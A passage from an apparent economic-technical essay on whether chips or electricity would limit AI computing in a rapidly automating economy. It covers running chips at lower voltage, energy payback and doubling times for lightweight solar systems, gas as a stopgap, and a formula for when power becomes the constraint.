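On Binder's figures, however, 200 gigawatts of leading-edge chips could replace about 2.2 billion workers, or about 950 million with the efficiency penalty for simpler chips. A single year's production would then automate much of the economy, and much of the later demand would have to come from other uses, such as training and research. If each worker needed 100 petaflops instead of one, 200 gigawatts of leading-edge chips would replace only 22 million people, and there would be a severe shortage of electricity.

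### Running cheap chips slowly

An operator with more chips than power could run all of them more slowly at a lower voltage instead of leaving some switched off. Each operation would then use less energy. In the formula C = min(N·r, P/e), lowering the voltage reduces N·r and raises P/e. The best voltage is the one at which the two are equal, unless the chips first reach the voltage at which they use the least energy per operation.

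Switching energy varies with the square of the voltage. Going from 0.9 to 0.65 volts multiplies it by (0.65/0.9)², or 0.52, a saving of 48%. To estimate the loss of speed, engineers often use

speed ∝ (V − V_t)^1.3 / V

where V_t is the transistors' threshold voltage. If that is 0.35 volts, the chip runs at 63% of its former speed. The same work then takes 1.6 times as many chips and about half the switching energy. With three times as many chips, the operator could do 1.9 times as much computing on the original power.

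Memory and networking save less, because their energy doesn't fall with the processor's voltage. If a system like the CloudMatrix spends 60 to 75% of its energy on logic that normally runs at 0.9 volts, the lower voltage would reduce its penalty from 2.3 to about 1.5 or 1.6. The additional chips would also need memory and network connections, which use some power even when the processor is slow.

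Measurements on real chips confirm the basic effect. In 2012 Intel presented Claremont, an experimental 32 nm processor that could run close to the threshold voltage of its transistors.

| Voltage | Clock speed | Power | Energy per clock cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 V | 915 MHz | 737 mW | 805 pJ |
| 0.45 V | 60 MHz | 10 mW | 170 pJ |
| 0.28 V | 3 MHz | 2 mW | 670 pJ |

At 0.45 volts the processor used about 170 picojoules per cycle, 4.7 times less than at full voltage, but it ran 15 times slower. Switching energy falls with the square of the voltage, which would have brought it down to about 113 picojoules, so leakage was probably already a large part of the total. Below 0.45 volts, energy per cycle rose again, and by 0.28 volts leakage during the much longer cycles had cancelled most of the saving.

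Huawei's folded phone chip, which saved much of its power by running more cores slowly, shows the same trade-off on a recent process.

Few operators of AI chips would choose to run them slowly today, because the chips cost so much more than their electricity. Slow operation would make much more sense in an economy with plentiful, cheap chips and little power. Leading-edge chips can run slowly too, but they benefit less because they start at around 0.7 volts. Lowering the voltage to 0.45 volts would cut their switching energy by 59%, compared with 75% for an older chip that starts at 0.9 volts. Slow operation therefore narrows the efficiency gap between old and new chips but doesn't close it.

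### How quickly power could multiply

An automated economy could also build more power stations, but their energy payback time limits how fast it can add them. This is the time a power station takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. If solar panels have a payback time of one year, total solar capacity can't grow at a continuous rate above 100% a year, so it takes at least 0.69 years to double, even if all the electricity goes into making more panels. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* argued that the energy needed to build solar-powered factories makes their minimum doubling time longer than Davidson and Hadshar estimated.

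Present solar technology slows the growth of Binder's economy. In his fourth part, he leaves out equipment that serves only human workers, which raises the maximum growth rate to 1.15 a year. Replacing fossil fuels with electricity from today's solar farms cuts it to 0.48, or a doubling every 1.4 years. The electricity sector then takes 1.6 years to produce enough power to copy itself. The next slowest sector he lists, machine tools, takes 29 days.

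Computing has a payback time of only ten days. This is how long data centres have to run to supply the computing that goes into building more data centres, and it doesn't include the years needed to build a fab. Chips could therefore hold up growth even though their payback time is much shorter than solar power's.

Binder then designs a solar power system meant to multiply quickly. Today's panels are heavy because they have to survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, panels could be allowed to wear out after a year, so Binder replaces the glass and frame with a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. The design uses two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light very well, each half a micrometre thick. Including weather protection, a square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts, so it generates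 the energy used to make it in little more than a day. Making the cables, power converters and batteries takes additional energy, as the table shows.

| Location of the user | Energy payback | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the panels, no storage | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Beside the panels, with storage | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 days | 16 days |

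Doubling takes longer than payback mainly because the economy also has to build the factories that make the panels. When growth is faster, factories are younger on average and have had less time to repay their own energy. For the 1,000 km system with storage, the growth rate g per day has to satisfy

10.4·g + 154·g² = 1

where the second term is the cost of the factories. The solution is 0.054 a day, which doubles the system in 13 days. Waiting for materials and for factories to start up raises that to 16. If the economy used factories like today's instead of the light ones Binder designed, doubling would take 32 days before those delays.

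These numbers are speculative. Nobody yet makes perovskite panels of this kind at scale, and a catalyst that the iron-air batteries need has been tested for only hundreds of hours. Binder designed the system with help from the AI model Claude, which also sized the factories, and he warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. But even if doubling took six months instead of two weeks, power could still grow faster than the rest of Binder's economy.

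Binder's choice of switches for the power converters closely parallels the choice of simpler chips. In both cases, a component that is easy to copy can be better even if it needs more of everything else. The best switches use silicon carbide, but its crystals grow too slowly for an economy that doubles so quickly. Binder instead uses ordinary silicon and accepts an iron core about 2.7 times as heavy.

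Cheap chips could also reduce the need for batteries. A data centre beside its solar panels could stop at night. Building the power system takes 0.15 megajoules per average watt without storage and 0.37 with it. This 2.5-fold saving would roughly cancel a 2.3-fold efficiency penalty. But sunlight peaks at noon, so using all the power would take about three times as many chips as a steady supply would. That would be wasteful with today's expensive processors but could be sensible with very cheap ones. The 460 gigawatts of less efficient chips would need about 11,500 square kilometres of Binder's panels, compared with 5,000 for leading-edge chips.

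Construction is far slower than this in practice. Epoch AI gives lead times of two to three years for a very large data centre or power plant, which is shorter than for a leading-edge fab. Solar farms and batteries can be built faster. In 2017, Tesla installed a 100-megawatt battery in South Australia in under 100 days. Permits and grid connections often take longer than the building work.

The world's solar capacity doubled from about one terawatt in 2022 to two terawatts in late 2024. Builders added around 600 gigawatts in 2024, but panels average only 15 to 20% of their rated power, so these additions supply about 90 to 120 gigawatts. At that rate, it would take about two years to install enough solar to power the 200 gigawatts of leading-edge chips, and more than four years for the 460 gigawatts of less efficient ones. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter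 has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Better efficiency offsets part of that growth, but AI's electricity demand is still rising faster than solar supply.

Gas could fill some of the gap. Generating 4,030 terawatt-hours in efficient plants would take about 730 billion cubic metres of gas a year, nearly a fifth of what the world burns now. Binder estimates that 790 trillion cubic metres remain recoverable, so there would be enough gas for a long time, although the emissions would be large. Getting turbines is a more immediate problem. In 2025, buyers of the largest ones faced waits of several years, and factories for turbine blades are also slow to expand. Smaller engines are easier to get but usually burn more fuel for the same output.

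### When electricity would become the limit

Whether power runs short depends on which grows faster, the chips or the electricity. Suppose the power available for computing is at first s times what the existing amount of computing would need on leading-edge chips. If computing capacity grows at rate g_c, power at rate g_p, and all the chips have an efficiency penalty k, electricity becomes the limit after

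t = ln(s/k) / (g_c − g_p)

For example, suppose an economy is willing to give computing ten times as much electricity as it does now, so that s is 10. Suppose also that chips double every year, while power grows at 0.48 a year, the rate in Binder's economy with today's solar panels. Leading-edge chips would then reach the power limit after about 11 years, and chips with a penalty of 2.3 after about 7. With a penalty of 10, power would be the limit from the start.

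If s starts out greater than k and power grows at least as fast as the chips, electricity doesn't become the limit. Chips that double only every two years would never catch up with power that grows at 0.48 a year. Coleman's estimate for advanced chips, 17 or 18% a year, is slower still. A lasting shortage of memory or packaging would also keep electricity from becoming the limit. So would Binder's redesigned solar power, since no plausible chip industry could double every month.

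Electricity would therefore become the limit only if manufacturers copied complete AI systems quickly, including the memory, while power stations remained slow to build. Computing would also have to use a large share of all electricity. On Binder's figures, that would require either much more than a petaflop per worker or a great deal of computing for other purposes. Electricity could still become the limit in some places much sooner.

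Simpler chips could still be worth making if electricity became the limit. Computing would then grow as fast as the power supply, at a level lower by the factor k. A k of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings of the power supply, and a k of 10 equals 3.3. If the power supply grew at a continuous rate of 0.48 a year, an economy using simpler chips would be about 1.7 or 4.8 years behind one with the same power and enough leading-edge chips to use it. But if leading-edge capacity took four or five years to double, it could still be far ahead of an economy that relied on leading-edge chips.

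Efficiency would matter more at that point, however. While chips are scarce, an efficient processor is worth little more than a simple one of the same speed. Once power is scarce, replacing a chip that has a penalty of 2.3 with a leading-edge one more than doubles the computing from the same electricity. There would then be good reason to build EUV machines, even if that took a long time, and to retire the simple chips as better ones arrived.
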